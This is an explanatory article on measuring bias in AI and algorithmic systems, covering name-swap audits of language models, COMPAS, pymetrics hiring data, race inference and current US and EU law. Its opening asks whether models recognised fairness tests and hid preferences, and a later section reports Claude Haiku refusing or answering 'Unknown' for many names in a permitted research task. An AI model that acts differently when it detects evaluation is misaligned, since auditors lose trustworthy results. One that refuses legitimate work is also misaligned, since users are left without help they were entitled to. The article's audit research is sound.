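In some of the rankings, the four applications were identical apart from names suggesting four different races. The models gave all four the same rank every time. Vohra and Ravikiran later showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time when given a list of options, and described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests when answering without a list.

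The experiment cannot show whether the models hid a preference because they recognised a test or had no preference to hide. In a control condition where the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models again gave equal ranks every time and again described 89% of the requests as fairness tests. A tie was a reasonable answer, because the instructions allowed ties and the four applications were nearly identical.

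An auditor can avoid the problem by disguising the test. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four profiles of different quality together, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. No single request compared identical people, but the effect of race could still be measured across many requests. All of their ranking results come from these disguised requests. When the models had no list of options to choose from, they described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. When they had a list, they described 70% that way, but they did the same for 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer.

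These results come from short prompts and synthetic profiles, mostly with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. A firm that uses a longer prompt or a model with reasoning on would have to test its own setup. It could disguise the test by mixing altered applications with real ones.

### Six groups and two runs

The profiles in that study came from a benchmark that Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentFairBench*. While building it, they found a statistical error in their earlier draft. A model's score for an application can change when the same request is repeated, so researchers need to know whether the gaps between groups are larger than this noise. The draft measured noise as the difference between two runs of the same request, then compared it with the difference between the highest and lowest scores across six groups. The second difference was about 2.4 times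 the first, which the team took for a substantial disparity.

Adding another draw can widen a range but never narrow it. Two dice, for example, differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by 4.1, even though all the dice are the same. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected range of six draws is 2.25 times that of two, so nearly all of the draft's 2.4 came from the mismatch in the number of draws. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of cases at random, two decisions differ 18% of the time, but six fail to be unanimous 47% of the time.

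The correction is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six draws of noise, which Morla and colleagues estimated from repeated requests. Of the 40 combinations of model, task and prompt they examined, 32 exceeded the noise level under the faulty comparison and 10 did under the corrected one. Those 10 are unreliable too, because the model involved gave almost the same score every time, which made the noise level close to zero.

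A spread can also miss a small effect that always runs in the same direction. Morla and colleagues therefore added a randomisation test, which shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled group averages are as far apart as the real ones. If names have no effect, every arrangement of the labels is equally likely, so the test does not require the noise to follow a bell curve. Four of the 34 combinations in the main analysis were significant after correction, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. The test shows that the labels matter but not which group differs. The direction, however, was more consistent than the individual test results. White men's names scored lowest both in the 12 original hiring profiles and in 12 that the researchers added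 later, whereas two of the four significant results came mainly from the added profiles.

That direction matches the results for teaching applicants and for most of the newer models that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested. In hiring, names seem to have only a small effect on recent models, usually in favour of women and minorities. But the effect varies between models and is sometimes too small to distinguish from zero.

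### Using a model's reading in a statistical test

Name-swapping experiments are harder to analyse when the system writes advice, because two answers can differ in many ways. OpenAI's study of user names used a model to label pairs of responses, then used subtraction to cancel out some of its errors. Another method, FiSCo, uses a model only to compare meanings and a statistical test to decide whether the responses are biased.

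*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FiSCo, a method for testing whether a chatbot's answers differ in meaning between groups. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for career advice once under each of ten men's names and ten women's names. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and checks whether another answer supports each one. The similarity of two answers is the share of their claims that the other answer supports. The 20 answers form 100 pairs with a man's name and a woman's name, and 90 pairs with two names of the same sex. If the name makes no difference, the two sets of pairs should be equally similar on average. FiSCo checks this with Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages.

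The same-sex pairs show how much the chatbot's answers vary anyway, so that ordinary variation is not mistaken for bias. Reading errors also matter less than they would if the model judged bias directly. They create a false difference only if they are more common in one set of pairs, for example because the model treats "she should apply" and "he should apply" as different claims.

The statistical test assumes that the 190 similarity scores are independent, but each answer contributes to 19 of them, so the 5% error rate is not guaranteed. Shuffling the group labels among the 20 answers, as in the randomisation test above, would avoid this assumption.

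Xu and colleagues found that FiSCo's similarity scores agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases. The full method correctly identified whether two sets of answers came from the same kind of person 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative. In one of these tests, the two people were a recent graduate and a middle-aged man with over ten years' experience. That is a far larger difference than a change of name, so it is uncertain how well FiSCo detects subtle effects.

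On older models, FiSCo flagged between 5% and 37% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of bias. For gender, it flagged 14% of prompts with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3 Sonnet. A test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of prompts even if names make no difference, so the result for Claude 3 Sonnet is no evidence of bias. A flag also shows only that the answers differ in meaning. Pension advice that differs between a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old could be flagged, but it might be good advice.

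A simpler design tests whether a classifier can predict the user's group from the reply. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, had three small open models answer emails to libraries from people with different names, and trained classifiers on the most frequent words in the replies. If the classifiers do no better than chance on new replies, the test has detected no systematic difference in those words. None of the 18 tests for race was significant after correction. For sex, two classifiers beat chance on one model's replies to academic library users, and the better one was right 56% of the time.

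The researchers traced the difference to a single word, "Dear", which began 66% of the model's replies to women and 48% of its replies to men. Wang and colleagues call their method a necessary first screen but not a sufficient test, because replies with similar wording can still differ in accuracy or in the quality of the sources they recommend.

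## Records of systems in use

A name-swap experiment tests a system on cases that the auditor wrote. Records of a system's actual decisions show how it treated real people, who differ in ways that an experiment holds fixed. Few companies or public bodies release such records, and those released can contain mistakes that mislead everyone who analyzes the records.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the program that US courts use to predict reoffending, became the best-known case in the field after Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that it was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people rated in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only those rated before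 trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
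| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the errors hurt Black defendants and helped white ones.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both races. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, found a similar match at individual scores. Among people who scored 7, for example, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

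Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same counts. They conflict in the way Chouldechova's identity describes because Black defendants in these records reoffended more often overall (51% against 39%).

Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a score fair if it meant different things for different races, but they did not dismiss ProPublica's finding. They suggested that courts use the scores differently, for example by using electronic monitoring instead of money bail, so that a mistaken rating would not put someone in jail.

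Northpointe's standard did not hold between men and women. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended but only 47.5% of women, so the label overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Precision was only approximately equal between races. The table shows a gap of 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 7.7. Tang and colleagues, using a different method on ProPublica's data, found a statistically significant gap.

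The data also contained a serious error. ProPublica's criminal records ended in April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had been rated by April 2014. It dropped people rated later if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that this left 998 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people.

| | Original data (Black / white) | Corrected data (Black / white) |
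| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% / 23% | 45% / 23% |
| Precision | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's claim of equal precision looks weaker. The gap in precision grows to about 6 points, which is too large to attribute to chance, and "higher risk" ratings were more often right about Black defendants. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica had admitted a small error affecting four defendants, but neither side noticed the larger one.

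Barenstein found this error by plotting the number of cases by date. People who were rated in October 2014 and stayed out of trouble were missing from the file. Reading individual records would not have exposed the error, because someone who was rated that October and arrested again in December really did reoffend.

Angwin and colleagues opened their article with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS rated her a higher risk than Vernon Prater, a white man with a more serious record, but he reoffended and she did not. A model judge reading both files might well have flagged the ratings. But COMPAS also wrongly rated 349 white defendants as higher risk and 532 Black defendants as low risk, so a writer could have chosen a pair that suggested the opposite bias. Counts of both errors are needed to show which group each one affected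 more often.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because a more accurate tool can reduce both kinds of error. COMPAS's ratings were right for only about 65% of the people in ProPublica's data, so it had room to improve.

### Four million job applications

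ProPublica could calculate error rates because Florida's arrest records are public. Audits of hiring usually have to compare selection rates instead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

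Pymetrics assesses applicants through 12 or 16 online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, pymetrics turned down 41.8% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to consider those further.

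Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact, a difference in selection rates large enough to prompt an investigation under US employment guidelines. They followed guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The guidance compares each group with the most-selected group and sets two conditions. The first is the four-fifths rule, under which the impact ratio must be below 0.8. The second is statistical significance, which requires z to be at least 1.96 in

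z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined.

The hiring firm that interviewed 300 of 600 men and 136 of 400 women meets both conditions, with an impact ratio of 0.68 and a z of 5.0. The smaller firm that interviewed 30 of 60 men and 14 of 40 women has a similar ratio, 0.70, but a z of only 1.5, so it does not meet the test for adverse impact. A firm can also pass despite a large difference in rejection rates. If it rejected 2% of one group and 20% of another, its impact ratio would be 0.80/0.98, or 0.82.

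Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so pymetrics passes the four-fifths rule, as its own researchers had reported earlier. With so many applications, however, the gaps cannot be due to chance.

US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They tested positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for testing many positions.

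| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from this group, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

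Comparing each group with whichever group did best makes chance differences look larger, as in the six-group comparison that misled Morla and colleagues. If four equally large groups had the same true selection rate, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by 1.96 standard errors or more in about one position in five. Some of the uncorrected findings are therefore probably false, especially for Hispanic applicants, for whom only 6 of 46 remained after the correction. But chance is unlikely to explain why 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and only four against white applicants.

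### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
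| Warehouse job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71, against white applicants |
| Finance job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71, against Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures meet demographic parity exactly, but each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and Black applicants are at a disadvantage when they apply for finance jobs.

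Pooling can also hide a gap without an opposite gap to cancel it, if the auditor combines a few positions that have adverse impact with many that don't. This probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does, because so few positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Even pooling by occupation hid the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, one position in six had adverse impact against Black applicants after correction, but the combined impact ratio was 0.81.

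Pooling decisions across jobs can also create a gap. Suppose a warehouse job accepts 70% of both Black and white applicants and a finance job accepts 30% of both, while 80% of Black applicants apply for the finance job and 80% of white applicants apply for the warehouse job. The pooled selection rates are 38% for Black applicants and 62% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.61, although the rates within each job are equal. Laws that require impact ratios therefore need to specify which decisions an auditor may combine.

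### What the pymetrics records leave open

Pymetrics had already tried to remove bias from each model. In a company-funded study, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot say why gaps appeared anyway. One possibility is that a job's applicants differed from the people in the data pymetrics used to check the model.

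A model judge would have had little to assess here, because each case consists of numbers from a set of games, with no name, employment history or written reason for the decision. A name-swap experiment would not have worked either, because the models never received a name. Only a count of decisions by position could reveal the gaps.

The count does not show whether the gaps were justified or illegal. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have performed in the jobs, so they could not calculate error rates or look for an equally useful model with a smaller gap.

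Of the applicants who tried four positions, 10% were rejected by pymetrics for all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant could get the same score at two companies.

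The researchers contrast this with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies, in which repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and weak ones can expect repeated rejection even from employers with nothing in common. Still, Bommasani and colleagues could see the pattern only because their records followed each person across employers. An auditor looking at a single firm would miss it, whether by counting decisions or by reading them.

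### Meeting a criterion on the wrong outcome

Health systems in the US use algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

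The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. According to the longer abstract on The Living Library, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients because access to care is unequal. A Black patient could therefore be as ill as a white patient but have lower costs and a lower score.

Even a perfect prediction of costs would have ranked many Black patients too low, so an auditor who checked the predictions against actual costs could have found nothing wrong. Cleaner data would not have helped, because the cost records could be entirely accurate and still not measure patients' need for care.

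Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the outcome the algorithm predicted. They replaced it with a combination of predicted cost and the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

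A language model could have helped to catch this fault. From the algorithm's documentation, it could have flagged cost as a poor measure of need, and from patients' files, it could have flagged low scores for people with several uncontrolled illnesses. The researchers had to compare the groups using a direct measure of health to show that sick Black patients received such low scores more often, and how much this mattered.

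ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests as the outcome, but arrests are a similarly doubtful measure of offending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point to heavier policing in Black neighbourhoods and possible bias in arrest decisions, so reanalysing these data could not settle whether COMPAS predicted offending fairly.

*Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2026) proposes a method for cases where the recorded outcome is a human decision, such as a manager's approval of a candidate. It compares two sets of decisions without assuming that either is correct. Suppose one manager rates women a point higher than a colleague does, and men two points lower. The first manager favours women by three points relative to the second. The comparison does not show which of them is fair, but it gives the firm a specific disagreement to investigate.

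The problem also affects the human labels that auditors use to check model judges. Yu and colleagues describe research in which human annotators were more likely to label posts as hate speech if the posts were in African American English, and models trained on those labels did the same. An auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether the annotators were biased or the posts were more offensive. If the annotators were biased, a judge could agree closely with them by copying their bias.

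### When nobody recorded the group

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics collect it. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to guess race from. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants whose race was not recorded and could not test positions where too few applicants reported their race. The selection rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from people who do not.

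Asking people their race is the most direct solution, but many auditors have only names and addresses. The standard US method for inferring race from a surname and address is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people with that surname in the census, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the person's neighbourhood. The odds that the person is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%.

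Many researchers then assign each person to the most likely group, which mixes people from different groups and usually shrinks the measured gap. Suppose that 20% of the people labelled as women at the hiring firm are really men, and 30% of those labelled as men are really women. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured selection rates become

women: 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 50% = 37.2%

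men: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 34% = 45.2%

The gap falls from 16 points to 8, and the impact ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.82. The firm now passes the four-fifths rule because of the labelling errors.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested whether three small language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, infer race better than traditional tools. They used the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and linked them to party registration and age so they could compare the gaps calculated from inferred race with the true ones.

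Claude Haiku's apparent accuracy advantage over pyethnicity, a small model trained on voter records, came from skipping difficult names. Claude Haiku had the highest share of correct labels, at 89.3%, but it labelled only half of the voters and mostly refused or answered "Unknown" for the rest. Pyethnicity correctly labelled 90.0% of the voters that both tools labelled, and 94.1% of the half it was most confident about.

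Claude Haiku gave no label for 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when the true share was 25%. In a test on 200 names, the share that Claude Haiku labelled ranged from 1% to 82%, depending on how the request was worded.

The table shows how far several methods were from the true gaps between white and Black voters.

| Method | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
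| --- | --- | --- |
| True gap | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Claude Haiku's labels | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| Gemini's labels | 25.8 points | 5.7 years |
| Pyethnicity's labels | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| BIRDiE with BISG (county) | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

Every tool that assigned each voter to one group understated the registration gap, by 36% to 65%, mostly because of mislabelling. The error in the age gap came mainly from missing labels. The Black voters for whom Claude Haiku returned "Unknown" were older than average, so the ones it labelled made Black voters look younger than they were. This accounts for 4.4 of the 6 years by which Claude Haiku overstated the age gap. Using pyethnicity to fill in the missing labels nearly eliminated the error in the age gap but increased the error in the registration gap.

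A reader could see each refusal in the output and might spot a mislabelled name, but could not tell from these whether the errors widen or narrow a gap. Pipal and colleagues found the direction by comparing the results with voters' own answers.

Simple weighting by race probabilities did worse than assigning each person a single label, understating the registration gap by 58% to 81%. If someone has a 67% chance of being Black, weighting counts two-thirds of their registration towards the Black average and a third towards other groups, which still mixes the groups. BIRDiE, the most accurate method for the registration gap, estimates race and the outcome together, so a person's party also helps to indicate their race.

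BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to the name. This assumption is plausible for a system like pymetrics that never receives names. It would fail for a résumé screener that penalises distinctively Black names, because Black applicants with such names would have lower selection rates than other Black applicants. An auditor of that screener needs self-reported race for at least a random sample of applicants to check whether the inferred gap is right.

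## What laws and regulators ask for

An auditor can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them, and many US employers keep these records because federal rules require it. Some rules require employers to calculate selection rates, and others require companies to look for bias but don't specify how. The US government is withdrawing much of its guidance on selection rates, while some states and cities are adding requirements.

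### Rules that require numbers

The four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines to apply Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against discrimination at work. The agencies may act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one if it is based on small numbers.

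A hiring tool can fail the four-fifths rule and still be lawful. Under the guidelines, a tool with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, for example with data showing that its results predict job performance. Suppose 50% of a firm's male applicants and 35% of its female applicants could do the job. A program that perfectly identified these qualified applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.70, and the firm could defend it with a validity study. If another tool were about equally valid but had less adverse impact, the firm should use that tool instead.

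Under the guidelines, federal agencies look first at the whole hiring process. Suppose a program passes 80% of men and 50% of women, and interviewers then hire 25% of the men and 40% of the women who passed. The program's impact ratio is about 0.63, but 20% of each group is hired, so the agencies would usually leave the program alone. A woman the program rejected could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

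Two other provisions of the Uniform Guidelines matter for language models. If an employer uses an "informal or unscored" procedure that has adverse impact, it should remove the impact, replace the procedure with a validated, scored one, or find another legal justification for it. This seems to cover a chatbot that reads applications and writes its opinion of each. The agencies may also infer adverse impact if an employer has not kept data on it and a group is under-represented in its workforce. The Guidelines do not apply to age or disability discrimination.

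New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent audit from the past year and post a summary of it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published ratio might help someone who sues.

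Few employers publish audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. New York State's comptroller also found weak enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants rarely know what software screened them, so it is unsurprising that few complain.

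### Rules that require an examination for bias

The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not name a statistical criterion, so one provider could test for equal error rates and another for calibration, and each could pass a system that the other would fail. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

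Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For hiring and credit systems, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the Act as amended.

California relies on its existing discrimination law. Under regulations that took effect in October 2025, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a claim against an employer and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and extensive the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that employers cannot escape liability by arguing that software made or heavily influenced a decision. It also describes bills that would add duties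 on testing and transparency.

Colorado's AI law of 2024, as passed, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required those using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year. It set no method for measuring discrimination. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 while they argued over replacing it, so the 2024 text may not reflect a company's present duties.

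A model judge could help with an examination under any of these rules, for example by searching training data for demeaning descriptions of a group or reading a chatbot's letters to applicants. In California, though, the quality of the testing can be challenged, and an employer that does not know the model's error rate would have trouble defending its testing.

### Political neutrality in federal contracts

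A July 2025 executive order requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these requirements into contracts.

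The order directs the budget office to let vendors disclose ideological judgments through a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A vendor could submit a report from a political bias grader like OpenAI's or Anthropic's as an evaluation. The order does not require the vendor to show how often the grader agrees with people.

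Such a report would still be weak evidence of a violation, because the prohibition concerns what developers did intentionally and a grader measures only the answers. A model's training text can make it lean to one side without anyone intending it. Training instructions and system prompts are better evidence of intent. An agency choosing between vendors also cannot compare their reports directly if each vendor wrote its own questions and rubric. The agency could instead run the same test on every model and have people with different political views check a sample of the grades.

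### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Title VII prohibits intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. It also prohibits some practices that are neutral on their face but exclude one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. Such exclusion is called disparate impact, and impact ratios are evidence of it. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and Congress later wrote it into the statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

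In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement. The law firm Jackson Lewis later reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would halt its investigations of such claims. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to review the agency's interpretation of the law, and on 9 June 2026 the office replied that the interpretation was unconstitutional.

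The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race to avoid it. Its memorandum describes the traditional approach as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). The memorandum keeps disparate-impact liability but makes it much harder to establish. The table compares the steps of a case under the statute, as courts have usually applied it, with the Justice Department's summary of the memorandum.

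| | Usual approach | June 2026 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claimant shows | A particular practice causes unequal results | The specific practice directly caused the unequal results |
| The employer shows | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose |
| A fairer alternative | A second way to win if the employer proves necessity | Something every claimant must identify |

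Under the memorandum's interpretation, employers can safely use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores that relate generally to job performance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell quotes it as leaving employers liable for "arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". It is not obvious whether that includes using a language model that rejects applicants for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The employer could say that the model screened for relevant skills, but would have little evidence of this without a validity study.

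Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes the memorandum's premise in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every racial group and both sexes. She also rejects the administration's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Supreme Court decision about drawing an electoral district by race, because the employment provisions are race-neutral. In a related reply, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the office has misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute.

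The memorandum binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). A court could adopt the memorandum's reasoning, but until one does, a rejected applicant can bring the same disparate-impact claim as before, though the EEOC is unlikely to help.

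Other agencies have followed. In July 2026, the Education Department dropped its rule against school policies with unequal effects (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Effective 31 July, the federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, but agencies must still use job-related methods to select staff (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). In October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records.

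The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to a July analysis by the law firm Ogletree. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to withdrawing the guidelines. Employers would lose their accepted method of proving that a tool is valid, but they would still be liable if it isn't. Ogletree expects that courts may still treat the method as persuasive.

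Changes to record-keeping could affect auditors more than the loss of the four-fifths rule, which anyone can still apply. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by job category, race and sex. It estimates that these reports cost about $273 million a year. The reports cover only the people a firm employs, so auditors can't use them to calculate selection rates. A separate plan would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse a selection procedure by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an auditor would have to infer applicants' race from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

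Ogletree advises employers to keep collecting the data, partly because they may need it to defend themselves. A growing number of states and cities require pay reports or bias audits, or enforce disparate-impact standards of their own. The firm also suggests running the analysis through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects it. This is sensible for employers, but it means many of the best audits may never become public.

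### What a claimant has to show

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how these rules apply to hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, brought the case in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

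In 2024, the court let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. In 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

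The case was still at an early stage in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that position "odd" because it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of every other state instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

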